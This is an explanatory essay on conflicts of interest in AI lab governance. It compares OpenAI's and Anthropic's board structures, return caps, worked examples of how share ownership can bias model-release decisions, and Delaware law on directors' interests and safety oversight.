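# Conflicts of interest in AI lab governance: shareholder ownership and independent boards compared

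## What are the two models of governing an AI lab?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. A lab's governance rules determine who appoints its leaders, whose interests those leaders must serve, and who gets the money if the company succeeds. Two of the largest labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), adopted unusual rules early on because their founders thought AI could greatly harm or benefit people who would never be customers or investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and capped what investors could earn in 2019. Since October 2025 it has had ordinary shares with no cap, though a nonprofit still appoints its directors. Anthropic has no cap either, and its shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. Critics of OpenAI's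 change argue that ordinary shares make a lab's leaders less willing to hold back a dangerous model.

### Boards and fiduciary duties

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's management. It hires and can fire the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger, but it does not run the company from day to day. That matters for safety because executives usually decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Unless the rules give directors their own say over releases, they can only pressure the executives or replace them.

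Directors look after something that belongs to other people, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, this consists of a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. Directors of a conventional company owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit owe them to its mission.

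Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public at shareholders' expense, but usually only shareholders can enforce directors' duties. When Anthropic explained why it had created its trust, it pointed out that only shareholders can normally elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares as well.

### How shares turn profit into personal wealth

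Equity means ownership shares in a company. A share usually gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's money. Companies can pay out profits to shareholders, but young companies rarely do, and their shareholders gain by selling to buyers who expect profits later. The share price therefore rises as soon as people expect more profit, possibly years before the company earns it.

Labs also pay staff in shares, so people who never invested any money can become very rich. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed in court in 2026 that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. He had invested none of his own money, and OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His share was therefore about 3.5%. News that raised or lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would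 change his wealth by about $3 billion.

Voting power in a company can be legally separated from a financial stake in it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, which set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that it would keep this power even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, reads the 26% figure to mean that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but the figure measures ownership, and the nonprofit still has the power to choose directors.

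A return cap limits only what investors can earn. It sets their maximum payout as a multiple of the sum invested, and anything above that goes to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for its first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. The cap has no effect until an investor's return reaches it, after which they gain nothing from further profit. A cap that high therefore weakens the profit motive only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI had that case in mind, as it expected success to produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

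### Conflicts of interest

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a private interest could lead them to act against their duty, whether or not it does. Having a conflict is not in itself misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one even if they rule fairly. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from the decision. Nobody then has to work out whether the shares influenced the ruling, which even the judge may not know.

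Brockman's stake gives him a conflict of interest in any decision that could affect OpenAI's value. This is not evidence that he has made any bad decisions, and he testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission".

People also use "conflict of interest" more loosely. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI on its agreement with California, describes a "structural conflict of interest" because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These directors face a clash of duties because they serve two bodies with different aims, but they have a private interest only if they also, for example, own shares in the company or do business with it.

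A disinterested director has no financial stake in the decision at hand, while an independent director, under stock exchange rules, has no material tie to management but may own many shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists ten of the nonprofit's eleven directors as independent, all except the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their listing as independent does not establish what any of them owns. Under the MOU, the company's board itself determines whether one of its directors has an interest that could compromise their judgment.

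Altman is the reverse case, because as chief executive he cannot be independent, yet he has almost no financial stake in OpenAI. He testified that he has no direct stake, only an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) covers an interview in which he called his decision not to take shares a mistake because it had made people trust him less. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". A person without shares has one fewer motive to rush a release, but ambition and the wish to beat a rival can remain, and the legal meaning of "disinterested" does not take those motives into account.

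### The two pure models

In the shareholder model, shareholders elect the directors and can earn unlimited returns. Directors and executives usually own shares too, so they gain when other shareholders do. This model can raise the billions of dollars needed to train frontier models, which few donors can match. Success is also easy to measure, and shareholders can vote out a board that fails.

The weak point of shareholder ownership is externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. Anthropic's examples include factory pollution and the risk that banks pose to the financial system. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public has no contract with it and nothing to bargain with. A lab that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue and pays only for the damage that courts, regulators or customers force it to cover.

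In the disinterested model, the people with final authority have no stake in the profits, so they don't get richer by approving a release. Investors' returns either have a limit or go to charity. The familiar form is the nonprofit, which may earn money but has no owners to distribute it to. Ebrahim notes that directors of a charitable nonprofit may not take a share of its earnings.

The drawback of an independent board is that nobody outside it has a strong reason, or often any power, to remove it if it does its job badly, so the model depends heavily on who the members are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Raising money is also harder. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed billions and knew of no existing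 legal form that would let it both raise the money and protect its mission.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two models. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. The directors decide how to weigh the three, and shareholders still elect them unless the company arranges otherwise. Anthropic said it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because PBC status allowed its board to put the public ahead of profit but did not make the board accountable to anyone who wanted it to do so. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a special class of shares gives the trustees the power to elect directors.

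### Four features that separate the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic fit neither model, and calling either one "for-profit" or "mission-driven" explains little about how it is governed. A reader can learn more by asking who elects the board, whether its members hold equity, whether returns are capped, and which duty comes first.

| | Who elects the board | Equity held by its members | Return cap | Which duty comes first |
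|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2019 | No shareholder vote; the nonprofit's board controls the company | Only a minority may hold any, and they cannot vote where investors' interests and the mission may conflict | Yes, 100 times the investment for the first round | The mission, ahead of investors' returns |
| OpenAI today | The OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) appoints every director | The MOU sets no ban; Altman has no direct stake | None | On safety and security, the mission alone; otherwise a balance |
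| Anthropic today | The LTBT elects four of seven; shareholders elect three | Trustees may hold none; the rule does not extend to directors | None | None; directors balance three interests |
| Conventional listed company | Shareholders | Common, often as pay | None | Shareholders' financial interests |

Only the return cap has disappeared entirely. Both labs still elect directors in a way that is closer to the disinterested model, with a qualification in each case. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, so they control the choice of the other three directors.

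The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, is also a large shareholder. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The money is for charity and does not make any director richer, but the Foundation's budget depends on OpenAI's commercial success. The nonprofit also had a financial interest under the 2019 rules, by which it would have received everything above the caps. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, worries more about the people who sit on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

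On paper, OpenAI's directors now work under a stricter safety rule than Anthropic's, as the last column shows. The MOU forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests at all in safety and security matters, while Anthropic's directors must weigh those interests alongside other interests.

### The claim and what would test it

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, calls the change "a major loss for the public", though it grants that the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety. Such criticism rests on the claim that replacing disinterested control and capped returns with ordinary shares gives the people who make safety-relevant decisions a financial reason to favour release over caution, and that they act on it. A decision is safety-relevant if it concerns training, releasing, delaying or withdrawing a model, or safety staff and safeguards,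 and changes the risk to outsiders.

The first half follows almost directly wherever a release would raise the share price. It can still be wrong, because a shareholder also loses money when a released model causes a disaster. Owning shares can therefore be a reason for caution if the disaster is likely enough and the company would have to pay for it. The second half is about how people behave, so it can only be checked against the record.

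The strongest evidence in favour would be a single decision in which people with the same facts split according to who owned shares. A lab that cut its testing after its ownership terms changed, while its rivals did not cut theirs, would also count. So would a lasting difference in conduct between labs with and without a disinterested body, or a link between ownership and accidents in industries with a longer history.

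Evidence against the claim that equity makes labs hasty would include owner-controlled labs delaying profitable models on safety grounds. It would also include disinterested boards missing dangers or giving way under pressure, since the claim assumes that such boards add caution. If all labs speed up together regardless of structure, competition explains the haste better than equity does.

Most real episodes will be harder to interpret than this. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within four days, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety. The episode is good evidence about whether such a board can enforce its decisions, but it doesn't show much about whether directors without shares are more careful about releasing models.

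## Why might owning shares bias a safety decision?

OpenAI's founders believed that a company answerable to shareholders, Google in particular, should not be the one to build AI that could do most human work. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". The worry comes from the way a share pays out, and it applies even if shareholders are not greedy or reckless.

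A shareholder's gain grows with the company's success, without limit unless returns are capped. Their loss can't exceed the value of their shares, because limited liability lets a company's victims and creditors claim the company's assets but not its shareholders' homes and savings. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also be an externality, meaning it would fall on people outside the company. If the damage exceeded what the lab could pay, the lab would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest.

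A shareholder weighing a risky release counts all the possible profit but only part of the possible damage. They can agree with everyone else about the odds and still favour a release that is bad for the public.

Most of a lab's decisions involve no conflict between profit and safety. When Anthropic announced its trust, it said that public benefit and commercial success usually go together in day-to-day business, and that it wanted the trust mainly for extreme events. The conflict arises when a release will probably make a lot of money but has a smaller chance of doing enormous harm.

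### A worked example

Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for a stake in a lab, with returns capped at 100 times that sum, or $100 billion. The lab has a new model ready. If it delays the release for more safety work, the stake will certainly be worth $90 billion. If it releases the model now, there is an 80% chance that the stake will be worth $150 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that makes the stake worthless and does $500 billion of harm to outsiders.

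| Whose money counts | Delay | Release now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with no cap | $90 billion | 80% of $150 billion = $120 billion | Release |
| Investor with the cap | $90 billion | 80% of $100 billion = $80 billion | Delay |
| Nonprofit that receives the excess | Nothing | 80% of $50 billion = $40 billion | Release |
| Everyone, including outsiders | $90 billion | $120 billion minus 20% of $500 billion = $20 billion | Delay |

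Without a cap, the investor earns more on average from an immediate release than from waiting. The cap removes the top $50 billion of the good outcome, which makes immediate release worth less to the investor than waiting. Waiting is also better for the public, because the expected harm of $100 billion cancels most of the gain from releasing immediately.

The same figures give the highest risk that each party would accept. If everyone's losses are counted, the lab should wait when the chance of disaster is above about 9%. The investor would accept a chance of up to 40% without a cap and up to 10% with it. The capped investor's threshold is close to the public's only by luck. With a cap above $112.5 billion, the investor would again prefer release at the original odds.

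A cap also does nothing when the lab is less valuable. Suppose the stake is worth a tenth as much, $9 billion after a delay and $15 billion after a successful release, while the possible harm is still $500 billion. Release is now worth $12 billion to the investor with or without the cap, because no outcome comes near $100 billion. The expected harm is still $100 billion. A small lab with a dangerous model can hurt as many people as a large one, and its owners have less money at stake.

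The nonprofit receives whatever exceeds the cap, so it expects $40 billion from release and nothing from delay. It has no financial reason to wait, and would hold the model back only out of conscience or its legal duty to the mission. The cap weakened the investors' reasons to press for a release but not the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit's board had the final say under OpenAI's 2019 structure.

Caps on investors' returns can even turn them against safety spending. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) illustrates this with two people who own equal halves of a start-up worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average it adds $5 million, so an owner with no cap gains $2.5 million and supports it. An owner whose return is capped at $50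 million gains nothing if the feature pays off and loses $5 million if it doesn't. That owner will vote against it unless they care enough about the public to accept an expected loss of $2.5 million.

Weiss's result fits the release example. An investor close to the cap dislikes every gamble, and both a hasty release and an unproven safety measure can be gambles.

Even with a cap on what they earn from their shares, some investors have other reasons to want a quick release. Technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI start-ups partly to get early access to new models and to sell the start-ups computing power. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money that went into generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

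### How the incentive reaches the people who decide

Shareholders do not usually decide when to release a model. Their incentive matters only if it reaches the people who do.

Shares can bias a safety decision most directly when directors own them. A director with a thousandth of the stake in the example, and no cap, would expect $120 million from release and $90 million from delay, a $30 million incentive to approve release. In most decisions such a stake is useful, because it discourages directors from wasting the owners' money. Directors with no shares can feel some of the same pressure if shareholders elect them.

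Executives' pay probably matters more, since executives make most release decisions. Shares reward them for a higher valuation, and sales bonuses reward them for releasing on time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers giving staff and executives more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would control people's pay. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, while some of the harm might only appear decades later.

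Employees have less formal power than executives, but a lab can't function without them. A worker who receives only a salary has good reason to prefer a stable employer, because they would lose their job in a collapse and gain little from a boom. A worker who also owns a large block of shares could gain a lot from a boom, and so has less reason to prefer stability. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and in February 2024 its staff could sell shares at the higher figure. Skilled AI researchers can also find new work quickly, so they have less to fear from a collapse.

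*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers who own shares and whom the company cannot replace. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against outside shareholders but gave the profit motive to people with far more leverage. The chapter's main example is the staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, though it admits that its account of the staff's motives is speculation. Loyalty to Altman would also explain the revolt.

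Investors also have power over the lab because it will need more money. Venture capital firms, which fund young companies, pay in instalments so that they can refuse the next one. A refusal harms the company beyond the lost instalment, because other investors take it as a bad sign.

Weiss shows how an investor's threat to close the company can defeat even a board that cares only about the public. Suppose a product would be worth 5 units to society without an extra safety feature and 15 with it. The investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. The board gives in, because 5 units are better than none. If the product would do net harm without the feature, the board lets the company close instead, and society loses a product that the feature would have made worthwhile.

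In Weiss's example, nobody on the board owns shares, so banning directors from owning them would not help. Only a board that minimises risk above all else could completely resist the investor's threat, and Weiss thinks such a board would itself be bad for society. The threat depends on the investor being hard to replace, because a lab with other willing investors could turn to one of them.

### Why bias needs no bad faith

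A shareholder can favour release too often without knowingly putting money ahead of people's lives, because nobody can calculate the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. In the worked example, the public would want to wait if that chance were above 9%. Suppose honest experts' estimates range from 5% to 20%. A shareholder who found the lower estimates even slightly more convincing would sincerely believe that the release was safe, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

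People also choose labs partly by what they already believe about AI risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees who doubt the warnings about AI may choose less cautious labs with higher pay, and that sceptical investors may invest in those labs too. If a lab full of shareholders acts hastily, it is therefore hard to tell whether owning shares made them hasty or whether they bought shares because they were already optimistic.

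A sense of responsibility also matters. Hart and Zingales (2017) assume in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that people will give up money to do the right thing only if they feel responsible for the outcome. They cite a field experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might call. Many people take part in a release decision at a large lab, so few of them will feel responsible for it.

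### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales used that assumption to model how a well-meaning company loses its principles. A company can be "clean", with a profit of $100 and no damage to outsiders, or "dirty", with a profit of $150 and $60 of damage. The clean company is better for society, because it produces $100 net of damage and the dirty one produces $90. A shareholder with a vote compares the $50 of extra profit with the $60 of damage multiplied by the weight they give to other people's losses, and votes for clean if that weight is above five-sixths.

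A buyer who cares only about money offers $110 for the company, which is worth $100 clean and $150 dirty, and plans to later buy out anyone who refuses at a $105 valuation. No small shareholder can stop the sale, so refusing would only get them a worse price. They all sell, including those who would have voted to stay clean, and the buyer switches to dirty and makes $40. Nobody will buy a dirty company to clean it up, because a well-meaning buyer would have to pay $150 and then earn only $100. Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure "amoral drift".

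They grant that the takeover argument is weaker than it used to be. American law now makes it hard to buy out the holdouts at a much lower price, and companies have defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. A hostile buyer is also an unlikely threat to OpenAI or Anthropic while a nonprofit or a trust chooses most of their directors. The useful part of the theory for AI labs is the psychology. By the same voting rule, the investor with no cap in the release example would choose delay if they gave outsiders' losses just 30% of the weight of their own. Many people surely would if asked personally, but shareholders seldom are.

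One remedy Hart and Zingales consider, a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, is close to what the labs did. They think this works well for charitable foundations, which mostly decide who should receive money, so the directors' values matter more than their competence. In a business, it has a serious drawback because nobody can remove bad managers. An AI lab's board needs both the right values and the ability to judge technical risk, so both the benefit and the drawback apply to it.

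Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew similar lessons from Altman's firing and return. A company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors, according to a summary in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Tallarita also expected creative structures to struggle against the profit motive, because labs need so much outside money.

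### What a ban on distributing profit can do

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the usual explanation of why nonprofit businesses exist, which rests on the ban on distributing profit to the people in charge. Patients and parents often can't tell whether a hospital or school is cutting corners, so they have reason to prefer one whose managers can't pocket the savings.

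*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models an entrepreneur who takes the customer's money and then chooses a level of quality that no court can check. Lower quality saves money but hurts the entrepreneur in other ways, such as through a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. Someone who runs a nonprofit can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as nicer offices or shorter hours, which are worth less to them than cash.

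Suppose cutting a corner saves $100 and the entrepreneur would pay $80 to avoid the guilt. They would cut the corner in a for-profit company, where they keep the $100, but not in a nonprofit, where they can take the savings only as perks worth 60 cents on the dollar, or $60. In the model's notation, a for-profit owner raises quality until its marginal cost equals the non-cash penalty, *b*. The head of a nonprofit raises it until the marginal cost equals *b*/*d*, where *d* is the value of a dollar's worth of perks and is less than one.

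In this model, even an entirely selfish entrepreneur can gain from being a nonprofit, because customers will pay more if they trust the quality. That incentive does not extend to AI safety. The strangers whom a dangerous AI model might harm are not paying the lab, so the market does not reward it for sparing them. A ban on distributing profit still weakens the temptation to neglect safety, provided that the people in charge feel some guilt or fear for their reputation. If they feel neither, *b* is zero and the ban achieves nothing.

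Two of the model's other results apply closely to OpenAI. First, the nonprofit form is a believable promise only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and take the profits. Second, the form becomes less attractive as profits rise, so a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. The structure is therefore under the most strain when the sums are largest, which is when it is meant to restrain people. A return cap is a partial version of the nonprofit ban on paying out profits.

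Scholars disagree about whether nonprofits deserve the extra trust. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) argues that they are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, think that Hansmann's theory leaves too much out, since nonprofits control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, whose products customers can easily judge for themselves. They propose that a shared purpose can guide and motivate managers, partly filling the role that shareholders play in other companies.

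It is less clear that having a purpose beyond profit would make a company turn down profit. Carlsberg's foundation spends its dividends on scientific research, so selling more beer serves its purpose, whereas an AI lab's board may have to give up profit by withholding the lab's best product.

### Owners who have reasons for caution

A disaster would cost shareholders money too, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The worked example allows for this by making the stake worthless after a disaster, which is why the investor with no cap would refuse to release at a risk above 40%. But the public would want to stop at 9%, so even with these losses included, risks between 9% and 40% are acceptable to that investor and too high for the public.

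As a lab becomes more valuable, fewer harms exceed what it could pay for. OpenAI, worth $852 billion in 2026, could in principle pay for $500 billion of damage. If courts made it pay in full, its shareholders would have nearly the same interest in safety as the public. A lab worth $10 billion could pay for only a fiftieth of that damage. The argument that owning shares biases safety decisions is therefore strongest for smaller labs, for harms too large for any company to cover, and for harms that victims could not trace to a particular model.

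The example also assumes that the investor cares only about the average result. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab might prefer a certain $90 billion to a gamble worth $120 billion on average. A venture capital firm is more likely to take the gamble. It spreads its money over many companies, hoping that one or two will succeed spectacularly, so it can afford to lose any one of them.

Other owners may want caution because they plan to keep their shares for decades, or because they also own shares in many other companies. A pension fund with a stake in most large companies would lose money if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy. Some shareholders also act on principle. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which may have lowered the value of the shareholders' own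 investments.

This is a good reason not to treat all shareholders alike. It is less relevant to decisions about a particular release, because a lab does not put each new model to a shareholder vote. The owners closest to those decisions are founders and staff with shares, whose wealth is usually far less diversified than a pension fund's.

### Biases that remain without shares

Owning shares usually biases a decision-maker towards releasing a model. Without shares, their remaining motives are harder to predict, and some of those are also reasons to release.

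Prestige can also bias a safety decision. In an essay on nonprofits, Glaeser found signs that elite workers had taken control of hospitals, museums, universities and churches and ran them partly for their own benefit, though all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. The elite workers at an AI lab are its researchers. Many of them want to build the most capable model and be known for it, which gives them a reason to hurry even if the lab has no shares.

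Donors can bias a board too. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and an organisation that depends on donations has to keep its donors happy, even though their interests may differ from the public's. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's early funders, later started a rival lab, which stands to gain from delays at OpenAI.

Ideology may also bias directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call directors who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission "agents without principals", because they answer to nobody but themselves. A company also can't pay them for results, because nobody can measure a benefit to humanity. Most critics expect such directors to give in to commercial pressure and do too little for the mission, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much.

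The main case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

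Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's firing of Altman in the same category because most of the directors lost their seats and safety-minded researchers later left. They know of only three companies with such boards, so the pattern rests on two cases. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's case still shows that people can take large risks with a company for reasons unrelated to their own wealth.

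A person with no conflict of interest can still be wrong. Weiss separates conflict problems, where managers put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, where they fail to see the danger. Founders and engineers usually know the technology better than outside directors do, but a board may block a feature they correctly call harmless because it assumes their shares have biased them. Weiss concludes that when spotting a danger takes deep technical skill, founders with shares may sometimes make safer decisions than outsiders without them.

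## What does the law ask of directors with a financial interest?

A hypothetical director owns $50 million of shares in an AI lab and has to vote on releasing a new model. The lab's safety team wants two more months of testing, but releasing the model now would probably raise the share price by 10%, making the director $5 million richer. This is a conflict of interest in the everyday sense, but it would probably be one in law only if the director sat on the board of a charity, rather than that of an ordinary company or a PBC.

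### Why shares do not count as a conflict in an ordinary company

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves and acted in good faith for the company's benefit, so they rarely ask whether a decision was good. A shareholder who wants closer review usually has to show that the board acted in bad faith or lacked a disinterested majority. The directors may then have to prove that the decision was fair to the company and its shareholders, a much harder test called entire fairness.

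Much therefore depends on what makes a director "interested". Section 144 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* defines a material interest as a benefit that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment, "other than 1 which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". The $5 million comes from a price rise that every shareholder enjoys in proportion to their holding, so it is not a material interest, however large it is. Section 144 covers deals in which directors or their other businesses are involved, which a model release normally is not. But the Delaware Supreme Court made nearly the same distinction for board decisions in general in *Aronson v. Lewis* in 1984.

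The rule suits its purpose of stopping directors from enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense. A director with a large holding loses money whenever the other shareholders do, so judges often treat the holding as a reason to trust the director. A Delaware court can therefore find a director disinterested even if the vote could make them millions. The test does not cover harm to the people outside the company who would suffer most from a dangerous model.

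The law is stricter about private gains. Suppose the lab rents computing power from a firm that a director owns. Under section 144, the deal is protected from challenge over this conflict if the director discloses the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, the approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. The deal is also protected if the disinterested shareholders vote for it or if it is proved fair. Delaware law does not require recusal, so the interested director can attend the meeting and even vote.

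Delaware's legislature gave these rules their current form in March 2025. Some shareholders argued that the changes were unconstitutional, but the state's Supreme Court upheld them in February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

### What stock exchanges mean by independence

A company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange normally needs a majority of independent directors. Nasdaq's rules don't count a director as independent if they work for the company or did in the past three years, or if they received more than $120,000 from it in a single year of that period, apart from directors' fees and a few other payments. Certain family or business ties also disqualify a director. Owning shares does not by itself do so, because the rules are mainly about independence from management, according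 to Nasdaq's guidance.

Since 2025, if the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's test, Delaware judges must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes this presumption as "heightened", and a shareholder can overcome it only with substantial and specific facts about a material interest or relationship. The director with $50 million of shares could pass Nasdaq's test and would then benefit from this presumption.

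Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors, from some of its rules. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, and people who are not independent can set executives' pay and choose candidates for the board. It still needs an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and its independent directors must meet regularly without management. Anthropic uses this exemption. The exemption can give executives more influence over a board, but it does not change how many shares directors may own, because the ordinary rules set no limit.

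### The duty to monitor safety

A director without a conflict can still breach the duty of loyalty by ignoring a danger. Lawyers call this a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case. The leading modern example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products, as Atkins and Lockwood recount in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A lower court dismissed a shareholder's lawsuit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019.

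The Delaware Supreme Court found it reasonable to infer that the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had no system for monitoring food safety, a subject central to its business. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's minimum standard, which is that directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up reasonable monitoring. Model safety is surely just as central to an AI lab, so a lab's directors would risk liability if they never asked about it.

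In *Marchand*, the court also doubted that one Blue Bell director could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, because the director had risen through the company with the help of the family that ran it. Delaware judges can therefore treat gratitude to a colleague as a source of bias in a case where they would not treat $50 million of ordinary shares as one.

Two lawsuits against the aircraft maker Boeing show how far directors' duty to monitor the company extends. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company law disputes, allowed shareholders' claims against the directors to proceed but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The parties then settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a board committee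 on aerospace safety. The money went to Boeing, not the victims' families, because the shareholders were suing on the company's behalf.

In January 2024 a door plug panel blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of warnings and set a production schedule that Boeing could not meet safely. Critics fear that the boards of AI labs will do much the same with schedules for releasing models. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the Boeing case in August 2026, before trial (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026).

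The difference was that Boeing's board now had a monitoring system and used it. The directors discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. American regulators found 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules after the accident, but the shareholders still had to show that the directors had knowingly neglected their duty. Even gross negligence would not have been enough. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

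Zurn also relied on a distinction between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but judges almost never hold them liable for misjudging a business risk. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the ruling treated the alleged warnings as "yellow flags" at most. All three are partners at the firm that defended Boeing, so they have an incentive to read the ruling broadly, but the opinion supports them on this point.

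Now suppose the director votes to release the model, most of the board agrees, and the model causes a disaster. If the board received regular safety reports, heard the safety team's request and sincerely decided the risk was acceptable, a lawsuit would probably fail. Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff and experts. A law requiring the two months of testing would change the case, because the directors would have knowingly approved a violation. Without such a law, they must find out about the danger but have wide freedom to decide how to respond.

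### Public benefit corporations

If the lab is a PBC, the director must weigh the danger to the public as well as the shareholders' profit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* does not rank the three interests that directors must balance, so a board could delay the model to protect the public or release it to benefit shareholders.

Under section 365(c), owning a PBC's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. This rules out the argument that the director's $50 million in shares should be more of a problem in a PBC because the board has to balance shareholders' interests against two others, whereas an ordinary board mainly serves shareholders.

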